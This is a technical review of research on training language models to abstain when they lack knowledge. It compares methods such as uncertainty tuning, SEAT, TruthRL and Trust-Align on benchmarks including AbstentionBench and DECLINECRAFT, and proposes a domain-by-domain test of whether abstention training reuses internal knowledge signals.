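Training can also use uncertainty estimated by asking a model the same question several times. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) taught models to add hedges such as "possibly" instead of declining to answer. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult trivia dataset, and measured how often the other samples were consistent with a given answer. They mapped 25% consistency to "unlikely", for example, and anything above 90% to "certain". They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers with these hedges added.

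This method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, never tells the model whether an answer is correct. The labels come entirely from the model's behavior, so learning them requires some information that predicts how much its answers vary. To score a hedged answer, Eikema and colleagues use

1 − |D − C|,

where D is the confidence that the wording conveys and C is the consistency of the samples. They average the scores over levels of consistency, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

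On PopQA, OLMo2 13B, an open chat model, scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. The original model reached only 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty. The trained model also scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, though it was not trained on questions from either dataset. Its accuracy on the three datasets fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

In the published examples, the hedge often comes before the answer. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model first called its answer unlikely and then named Bryan Elsley, so it had some estimate of its uncertainty before it wrote the name. A version that placed the hedge after the answer did worse, with a PopQA score of 0.73, even though the model could read its answer before choosing the hedge. Eikema and colleagues suggest that a hedge within the sentence is more natural and so easier to learn. These results are consistent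 with a reusable confidence signal, but they come only from the models' outputs. The model could have produced some of them by recognizing types of question that usually produce varied answers.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses repeated answers to decide how strongly each example should affect training. For every question, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B generated five answers, and the share of correct ones became its knowledge score K. If K was zero, the training response was the reference answer followed by a special "I don't know" token. The method multiplies the loss on each example by

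(5K + 1) / 6,

so a question that the model always gets right has six times the weight of one it always gets wrong.

This knowledge-weighted tuning produced far less false abstention than R-Tuning on general, medical and science questions. The table shows how often each model added the token to correct and wrong answers. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

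| Dataset | R-Tuning: correct / wrong | Odds ratio | Knowledge-weighted: correct / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 50% / 90% | 8.5 | 11% / 56% | 10 |
| MedQA (medical) | 75% / 90% | 2.8 | 22% / 51% | 3.7 |
| SciQ (science) | 44% / 74% | 3.5 | 4% / 22% | 7.5 |

The trained models became more selective on all three datasets, but most of the drop in false abstention comes from adding the token less often everywhere. The weighting makes this likely, because the 48% of HaluEval training questions with a score of zero carry only about 19% of the total weight under this scheme. The rate of false abstention was 22% with equal weights and 26% with weights that favor unfamiliar questions and give the zero-score examples about 65% of the total.

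The token also became steadily less frequent on test questions as the knowledge score rose, although the training responses included it only when the score was zero. This looks like a graded signal of knowledge, but some of the gradient would appear without one, because the weighting favors answers without the token more strongly as the score rises and because a score based on five samples is noisy. A model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time will get all five samples wrong about a third of the time.

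The token comes after the answer, like the statement of certainty in R-Tuning's main version. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports that the token's probability stays near zero until the end of the response, and that putting the token last worked better overall than putting it first. The results are therefore better evidence about recognizing a doubtful answer than about signals present before it. The study compares the models' output probabilities before and after training, not their internal vectors.

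### When new facts destroy abstention

If abstention depends on an internal signal, training for another purpose might destroy it. *SEAT*, first released in 2025 and later revised, tests this by teaching new facts to chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers fine-tuned the models on two sets of synthetic facts, PISTOL and TOFU, and on news from the first half of 2025, then asked about other things the models could not know.

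Before fine-tuning, Llama answered that it was unaware of any death that Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025 (he announced Pope Francis's death). After conventional fine-tuning on PISTOL, which is unrelated to this event, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. The table shows how often human judges found that Llama's answers to a set of unverifiable questions appropriately acknowledged ignorance.

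| Fine-tuning method | PISTOL | TOFU | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, all weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Replay of unfamiliar examples | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

SEAT, which is also the name of the method, changes fine-tuning in two ways. It freezes a random 80% of the weights, which limits how far the model's internal vectors move. It also copies each training example with the subject's name replaced by a fictitious one, and penalizes the new model for responding differently from the original on these copies. The total loss is

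L = L(new facts) + γ · KL(p_original ‖ p_new),

where KL measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the original's on the changed examples, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. After training on PISTOL, freezing alone preserved abstention on 80.6% of the unverifiable questions and the penalty alone on 63.0%, compared with 95.4% for both.

*SEAT* also measured the internal vectors. In Llama's final layer, the last-token vectors for familiar and fictitious facts formed separate groups before conventional training on PISTOL merged them. Familiar facts and the new PISTOL facts then became indistinguishable from the unseen TOFU facts. When the researchers froze more of the weights, the vectors for questions about unseen facts moved less, and they hardly moved along a direction related to abstention. The vectors for questions about the newly learned facts still moved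 a long way.

This supports the idea that abstention fails when training displaces the activations it depends on. But the final layer is a poor place to check whether the knowledge signal was lost, because its vectors directly determine the next word and so already reflect the choice to answer or decline. The groups in the final layer could still have merged if training had left the signal intact in earlier layers and only cut its link to abstention.

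The mathematical argument in *SEAT* has the same limitation. Let A be the average tendency to abstain, h the final residual-stream vector and W the matrix that converts it into scores for words. If small changes in these scores cause only small changes in the tendency to abstain, then

|A(new) − A(original)| ≤ L · ‖W‖ · E‖h(new) − h(original)‖,

where L limits how quickly that tendency can change. A large loss of abstention therefore requires a large movement of the final vectors, at least relative to this scale. That would be true whether training damaged the detector, weakened the link or changed the threshold.

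Conventional fine-tuning may also teach the model to answer whenever a question is unfamiliar, since every training example pairs an unfamiliar subject with a confident answer. If so, Kang and colleagues' explanation would account for the collapse even if the knowledge signal were undamaged. The penalty in SEAT counteracts this because the new model has to match the original, which often abstains on fictitious names. The penalty therefore supplies, in effect, examples of abstention that no one has to write.

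Freezing weights is better evidence for displacement because it adds no such examples, but it still doesn't show whether the displaced activations belong to the signal or to the link. Researchers could test this by taking a probe trained on an earlier layer of the original model and applying it to the model that had lost abstention. If the probe still worked, the signal would have survived, as the old abilities did in the wrapper experiments.

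### Which training examples affect abstention most

Ordinary instruction data contains relatively few deliberate lessons in abstaining, so it is less obvious which examples shape the behavior. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for them with influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight of one training example would affect a trained model. For an example z with training loss ℓ(z), the estimate is

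I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here f is the average log-probability of suitable abstentions on 300 unanswerable questions. The gradients ∇ describe how f and the loss change with the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. A positive value means the predicted effect of giving the example more weight in training is stronger abstention.

Luo and colleagues applied this to four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected 2.5% of the training examples from each end of the ranking and retrained the models after doubling the weight of these examples, deleting them or rewriting their responses. One highly ranked example is a request for the social security number of Alice from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, followed by a refusal because she is fictional. An example at the other end is a question about whether two obscure pieces of music are similar,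 followed by a vague but confident comparison.

Doubling or deleting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses had much larger effects. Replacing the responses with abstentions made the models decline more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with answers made the models decline fewer. Both changes had larger effects than the same rewriting of randomly chosen examples. The response paired with an influential question evidently matters most, which agrees with the earlier finding on unfamiliar examples.

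Two results suggest that the increase in abstention on unanswerable questions did not come only from a lower threshold for abstaining. The gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds used to select the examples, and much smaller for subjective or underspecified questions. Luo and colleagues also found no substantial loss of precision, accuracy or general ability.

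They then used the method of Lavi and colleagues to find a direction for unanswerability in the models' internal vectors. Influential examples from both ends of the ranking scored higher on this direction than the training set as a whole. So the confident answers that taught models not to abstain also tended to be for questions the models represented as relatively unanswerable.

Luo and colleagues then tested the link more directly by choosing new examples purely for their high scores on the unanswerability direction and rewriting the responses. Replacing the responses with answers weakened abstention about as much as it did for the examples chosen by influence. Replacing them with abstentions did little to strengthen it, probably because many of the original responses already declined to answer.

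This training experiment comes closest to setting labels against an internal signal. Pairing the signal with answers made the models abstain less, as the reuse hypothesis predicts. But high-scoring questions probably also share recognizable wording, so the same data could have weakened a detector based on wording. The signal also concerns whether a question has an answer, not whether the model knows it. An experiment on missing knowledge would select questions by an entity-recognition or answer-confidence signal, match them for wording and fame, and measure the signal's link to abstention inside the model before and after training.

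## How far trained abstention can generalize

Under the reuse hypothesis, a model trained to abstain can separate known from unknown questions in a new domain only as well as its existing signal does there. Training strengthens the link between that signal and abstention but adds no information to the signal. Abstention should therefore carry over to some kinds of question without further training and fail on others, and it should be possible to predict which by measuring the signal in the original model.

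### Questions that existing signals may miss

If abstention training on obscure and invented people links a model's entity-recognition signal to "I don't know", the model should also decline questions about invented films and cities, because the entity latents in Gemma 2 respond to unfamiliar names of all these types. But the signal would not help the model decline a question it can't answer when every name in the question is familiar.

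| Kind of question | Example | Signal that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar entity, unknown attribute | Who taught LeBron James to read? | Answer confidence |
| False premise | In which year did LeBron James win Wimbledon? | Answer confidence or answerability, neither reliably |
| Missing context | How much prednisone should a dog get at 5 mg/kg, with no weight given? | Answerability |
| Fact newer than the training data | Who holds an office that changed hands last month? | Possibly none |

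*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about prednisone and dogs that a model may be unable to answer even if it knows everything about both. Questions whose answers have changed are probably the hardest kind, since the model may remember the old answer and be confident in it.

A model will tend to make up an answer when its internal signals fail to indicate that it doesn't know the real one, whether it declines by default or only when it sees an unfamiliar name.

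*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to abstain on questions where the frozen model gave its own answer a probability below a set threshold. The failures that remain after training are confidently wrong answers, which the probability could not identify as wrong. Here the researchers chose the signal and used it to label the training data. The reuse hypothesis predicts that a trained model will also miss the errors its signal misses when the labels come from another source and training determines which signal the model uses.

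The direction that predicted success on trivia was no better than chance on mathematical word problems, but a signal can transfer well within mathematics. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on GSM8K, the same set of word problems, worked almost as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. The gap was slightly larger when a probe trained on OlympiadBench was tested on GSM8K and compared with one trained on GSM8K. Both transferred probes beat every baseline.

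Varied training data can also improve generalization. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested probes that predict when a model will misread text in an image. On new datasets, the probes did worse than checking whether the model's repeated answers agreed. When the researchers trained the best kind of probe on their broadest dataset, its average accuracy on the others rose from 0.636 to 0.675, slightly above that of the agreement check. Abstention training on varied questions might similarly lead a model to use a more general signal, if it has one.

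### The limit for a single signal

The AUROC of a signal limits how well any policy based on that signal alone can abstain. The calculation that follows is this text's own arithmetic. It assumes that the signal has a normal distribution among known cases and another among unknown cases, with equal spread and a higher average for the unknown ones. If the model declines a share u of the unknown cases, it must also decline this share of the known ones:

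false abstention = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a signal with an AUROC of 0.745 and u = 80%, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842 and √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.745) is 0.932. The difference is −0.090, and Φ(−0.090) is 46%.

| AUROC | Declining 50% of unknown cases | Declining 80% | Declining 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% of known cases declined | 80% | 95% |
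| 0.745 | 18% | 46% | 76% |
| 0.874 | 5% | 22% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 7% | 25% |

The two middle rows are the values Che and Li measured for Gemma's unknown-entity and known-entity latents. Even with the better of the two, a model that refuses 95% of questions about unknown entities would also refuse about half the questions about known ones. In a domain where the signal can't distinguish known from unknown, the AUROC is 0.5 and the model would refuse both kinds of question at the same rate.

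Changing the threshold only moves the model along a row of this table. With a lower threshold, the model declines more unknown cases but also more known ones, and under these assumptions no other rule based on the same signal does better. When the link is weak, the model declines partly at random and does worse than the values in the table. Strengthening the link makes the decision more like a sharp cutoff and brings the model closer to those values, but further training of the link cannot improve on them.

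Combining signals can reduce the share of known cases that a model wrongly declines. If the two latents carried independent information, a policy that weighted them optimally would have an AUROC of about 0.91, and declining 80% of unknown cases would mean also declining about 15% of known ones instead of 22%. The benefit depends on the signals being wrong in different cases. If the two latents had a correlation of 0.5 within both the known and unknown groups (after reversing the sign of one so that both rise with unfamiliarity), the weaker latent would add almost nothing, and the share of known cases declined would stay at 22%. An entity-recognition signal and an answerability signal probably overlap less than two entity latents do, so a model that used both to decide when to decline could benefit more.

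These figures are only rough for real latents, because a latent that is exactly zero on many inputs is not normally distributed. A direction fitted to the whole residual stream may also separate the cases better than either latent. The table covers whole entities and excludes the borderline cases that Ferrando and colleagues left out.

### Early tests on unseen subjects

R-Tuning was an early attempt to measure how trained abstention generalizes. Zhang and colleagues split the subject areas of ParaRel and MMLU in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. The table shows average precision, out of 100, on the unseen half.

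| Model | ParaRel: R-Tuning | ParaRel: conventional | MMLU: R-Tuning | MMLU: conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 69.4 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 74.6 | 78.1 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA 13B | 77.3 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 67.4 |

R-Tuning is ahead in four of the six comparisons. Its largest advantage, 13.2 points for the 13B model on ParaRel, is partly due to a poor result for conventional tuning, which did better with the 7B model than with the 13B model. Conventional tuning with the 7B model also did slightly better than R-Tuning with the 13B model.

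Average precision is also a poor measure of abstention by itself. To compute it, the researchers sort the answers from most to least confident and average the share of correct answers as they go down the list. If the order were random, the score would roughly equal the model's accuracy, so a model can score higher by answering more questions correctly without ranking its answers any better.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models on five datasets together and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval-QA. R-Tuning again had higher average precision than conventional tuning, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that extends to other tasks. The reuse hypothesis would explain such a skill, because models could use one signal for all the tasks. But in these tests the models state their certainty after answering, so they could be judging the answer they have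 just written.

Later results showed a much larger drawback to this recipe. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* applied it to Llama 3.2 3B and tested the model on two unfamiliar question sets. The model marked 73.3% of its correct answers with "I don't know" on RefuNQ and 70.7% on SelfAware. With the paper's own method, which gives more weight to questions the model knows well, the rates were 19.7% and 17.1%.

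The published precision and accuracy also allow an estimate of how selective that method remained. On RefuNQ, the model added "I don't know" to about 55% of its wrong answers, and the odds of adding it were about 4.9 times as high for a wrong answer as for a correct one. On SelfAware, they were about 5.6 times as high. Both ratios fall within the range of 3.7 to 10 for the three kinds of question used in training, so the method stayed selective on new datasets, at least for answers the model had already written.

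The controlled study by Becker and colleagues is more informative about abstention before the answer, because they trained on general conversations and tested on biographies. Their full method, applied to Qwen3 4B, raised the number of people the model declined to describe from 4 to 252 out of 500. The share of supported claims in the remaining biographies rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Comparing the two models entity by entity, they found that almost all the refusals concerned entities that the conventionally tuned model hallucinated about. However, their model also declined some well-known entities in WildHalu, which covers a more varied set.

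This success is roughly what we would expect if abstention training reuses the model's internal knowledge signal, because a biography request contains little besides a name and the model must judge whether it knows the person. The same method made the model less selective on questions with false premises, where recognizing the names would not help. This difference is consistent with reuse, but Becker and colleagues did not measure the signal on either kind of question.

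### Success and failure across twenty datasets

AbstentionBench tests abstention more broadly, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions that Kirichenko and colleagues collected from 20 datasets. They grouped the questions into six kinds: those that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, lack a necessary detail, or leave the user's intention unclear. The datasets also contain answerable questions. A language model judges whether each response abstains, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

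Across the models and datasets, recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains) ranged from near zero on MediQ, a medical dataset, to almost perfect on Known Unknowns, a set of questions whose answers nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, for example, had almost the same average recall as the version with 8 billion.

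Such variation is hard to explain with a threshold alone. A model that is generally too ready or too reluctant to decline should be so on every dataset, unless its starting point differs greatly between them. A general "unknown" signal like the one Ferrando and colleagues found could explain the success on Known Unknowns, but so could the recognizable style of questions about the great mysteries. AbstentionBench reports what the models wrote, not their internal signals, so the low recall on MediQ could mean either that no signal was present or that the model did not act on it.

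The effects of training also varied by kind of question. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive versions of Tülu 3, which its developers published at every stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences improved recall for most kinds of question, but recall for questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. If so, what the model learned about abstaining in other situations did not transfer to missing context. One would expect this if abstaining when context is missing depends on a different signal, or if the training had taught the model to recognize particular kinds of question.

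Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the chat models they started from. Abstention recall fell by an average of 24%, even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further but left its abstention unchanged or lowered it.

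The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, so the information needed to abstain appeared in the reasoning but did not affect the reply. Training that rewards only correct answers could cause this by weakening the link between uncertainty and abstention, since it never rewards the model for declining to answer. But uncertainty in the reasoning is not always about whether the question can be answered, and counting it as abstention lowered the models' precision.

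AbstentionBench is better at finding missed abstentions than needless ones. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the models' precision is generally high and focus on recall, which a model can raise by declining more often. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without a large loss of precision, so some of the models could evidently recognize more cases that called for abstention than they acted on.

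### Questions about a game that keeps changing

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested newer models on facts that appeared after their training. They wrote 700 answerable questions from pages of a *Minecraft* wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025, and 300 unanswerable ones from pages created later. One unanswerable question is how many armor points a player's horse gets from copper horse armor, which was not yet in the game in March 2025. The correct answer is 4, but the models could not have learned that in training.

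The two groups of questions have similar wording. A classifier given the words of a question, except those that appear in page titles, distinguished the groups with an AUROC of only 0.57. This rules out many of the surface cues that earlier tests left open. The AUROC rose to 0.80 when the classifier was also given the item names.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models with reasoning both on and off. When the models had to rely on memory, they said they didn't know on an average of only 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. In a further 32.4% of responses, they denied that the thing in the question existed. Some models did this even when the prompt included passages from the older wiki pages. Given such passages, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 armor points.

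A denial of this kind could mean that the model registered the item as unfamiliar but made a claim about the world instead of admitting ignorance. Its entity-recognition signal would then have worked in the new domain but been linked to the wrong response. Early abstention training sometimes led models to make the same mistake. Thakur and colleagues did not look inside the models, so this explanation is untested.

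Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. With five passages from the older wiki pages, the average rate of correct abstention rose sharply, to 56.4%, and the models also attempted more of the answerable questions (97.3%, up from 90.6%). A lower threshold for declining cannot produce both changes. The passages presumably helped because the models could now check whether the text contained the answer.

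Reasoning had a less consistent effect than in AbstentionBench. Without retrieval, turning it on significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. With retrieval, it lowered correct abstention by only 0.9 points on average, with gains for most of the Qwen3 models and losses for most of the others. Neither model size nor release date was significantly related to correct abstention.

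### A moved threshold

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models whose developers had fine-tuned them to abstain. Two of them, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, are versions of Qwen2.5 trained to answer only from the supplied documents. All results in the table were obtained with retrieval. The share of answerable questions that the two original models declined is calculated from their published accuracy. The odds ratios are calculated from the two columns before them.

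| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Odds ratio | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 2% | about 23 | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 6.5 | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 4% | about 30 | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 6.5 | 57.4% |

Correct abstention in the 3B model rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. A benchmark of unanswerable questions alone would show only the improvement. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the training moved the models along the existing trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions, instead of beyond it.

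The models became less selective, as measured by the odds ratio. The normal distributions used earlier lead to the same conclusion. If training had only moved the original 3B model's threshold far enough to decline 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, the model would have declined about 36% of the answerable ones, but it actually declined 56.4%. These estimates are rough because the original models declined so few answerable questions, but they provide no evidence that training improved discrimination.

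A model that declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong should be noticeably more accurate on the questions it still answers. But Trust-Align 3B's accuracy on those questions improved by only 1.9 points, and the 7B model's got slightly worse.

This small change is the net result of two opposing effects. The original 3B model had an average accuracy of 43.2% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align declined. The published totals imply that its accuracy was about 57% on the ones Trust-Align attempted. So Trust-Align's abstentions partly tracked what the original model could answer. But Trust-Align itself got only 52.2% of the attempted questions right, so it seems to have lost some accuracy on them. The 7B model shows the same pattern, with about 65% for the original model on the attempted questions and 57.4% for Trust-Align.

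The third model, Abstain-R1, did better. It is a version of Qwen2.5 3B trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and explain what information is missing. It declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and 26.9% of the answerable ones. Much of this came from its special prompt, since the original model declined 75.7% and 24.1% with the same prompt. But with the prompt held constant, training still raised the odds ratio from 9.8 to 19, so it made the model more selective on questions quite unlike those it learned from.

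These results are limited evidence about the reuse hypothesis because the tests involve retrieval. A model with passages in its prompt can abstain because the passages lack the answer, without using any signal of its own knowledge. Trust-Align was trained to do this, whereas Thakur and colleagues also expect models to answer from memory. For 9% of the answerable questions, the search failed to find the passage behind the question, and a model that followed Trust-Align's training would properly decline most of these. Those questions account for only a small part of the 56.4%, but the test still measures a different skill from the one the model learned. Abstain-R1 had the opposite disadvantage, since its training included no retrieved text.

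### Comparing models that answer equally often

Most published results on abstention are hard to compare because the models answer different shares of the questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first hallucinates less and the second gives more correct answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing what to decline. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

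Their solution is to compare a trained model with the original one after adding an external filter to the original. The filter withholds the least confident answers until both answer the same share c of the questions. The error rate among the remaining answers is then

r = r₀/c − G(answer) − ((1 − c)/c) · G(distinguish),

where r₀ is the original model's error rate on all the questions. G(answer) is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions the model still answers. G(distinguish) is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

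Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. Then G(distinguish) is 0.8, and the error rate is 0.4/0.7 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.8, or 23% (16 errors in 70 answers). If training also corrects a net 7 of those 70 answers, G(answer) is 0.1 and the error rate falls to 13%, even though the model is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

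They applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The share was only 59.5% for a filter based on the original model's output probabilities. But it was 84.6% for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

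After TruthRL training, the model chose when to abstain as well as a good confidence measure on the original model would, but no better. This is consistent with the limit we would expect if training reuses existing signals. TruthRL may have taught the model to use information about uncertainty that it already had and that otherwise takes several sampled answers to extract. But training could also have created a new detector that happens to be about as accurate, and an average over nine settings is weak evidence about the cases where existing signals should fail.

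Training can also change the signals. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models only to answer accurately, the models' confidence signals often weakened, but a probe refitted to the trained model still distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as before. A signal measured in the original model may therefore remain after training but lie in a different direction, where a previously learned link to abstention would no longer pick it up.

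### A test for each domain

To distinguish the accounts, researchers could measure a signal in many domains before abstention training and see whether it predicts where the training helps. In the formal model introduced at the start, let D be the average difference in the signal between unknown and known questions in a domain. If training raises the strength of the link from a to a′, the logarithm of the odds ratio for declining should rise by

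gain = (a′ − a) · D.

If training raises the link from 0.5 to 2, a domain with D = 4 would gain 6, which multiplies the odds ratio by about 400. A domain with D = 1 would gain 1.5, a factor of 4.5, and a domain where the signal is uninformative would gain nothing. The gains should therefore be roughly proportional to D, with a slope that measures how much the link changed. If training only lowered the threshold, the gains would be near zero everywhere. If training built a detector from surface cues, the gains would depend on whether those cues occur in the new domain and would have no particular relation to D.

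The test could run as follows.

1. Fit a direction for the signal in the original model using the training domain, and keep it fixed. Measure its AUROC in each of the other domains, along with that of a classifier that sees only the wording and another that uses only popularity.

2. Record how often the original model declines known and unknown questions in each domain.

3. Train one copy of the model to abstain on one domain. Train a second copy on the same questions with the same number of "I don't know" responses assigned at random, to show how much of the change comes from a general readiness to decline.

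4. Measure both rates again in every domain, and compare the gain in discrimination with the AUROCs from the first step.

The results for each domain have to include false abstention, since the odds ratio depends on it. The test also needs a fair number of domains, because with only five or six, one unusual dataset could create or hide the relationship. A collection as varied as AbstentionBench would include several datasets where recognition should fail. Researchers should also measure the signal again after training, in case it has moved or weakened.

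Checking individual questions would be a stricter test. If a trained model depends on the old signal, it should make up answers mainly where the signal was wrongly low, and refuse questions it knows the answer to mainly where the signal was wrongly high.

A search of recent preprints found no study that ran this test, though several come close to parts of it. An and colleagues found that training on data selected with a probe improved results on three unseen question sets, but they did not report how well the probe worked on each set. The matched comparisons of TruthRL separate discrimination from accuracy but do not relate the gain to a signal measured in each domain beforehand.

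The most suggestive result comes from *You Only Pass Once* (2026), which adds a small component to a frozen language model and trains it to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. The component edits the model's internal state, and switching the edit off shows what it contributes. On data like its training data, the edit improved the separation of answerable and unanswerable questions by 7 to 8 percentage points. On a different dataset, the abstention score ranked the questions equally well with or without the edit (AUROC 0.93). In another version, the edit lowered the AUROC on new data from 0.92 to 0.86.

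This evidence suggests that the information that carried over to the new dataset was available without the edit, and that training improved results only in the domain it covered. This is close to what we would expect if training reuses existing signals, although fine-tuning a whole model could have different effects from attaching a component to a frozen one.
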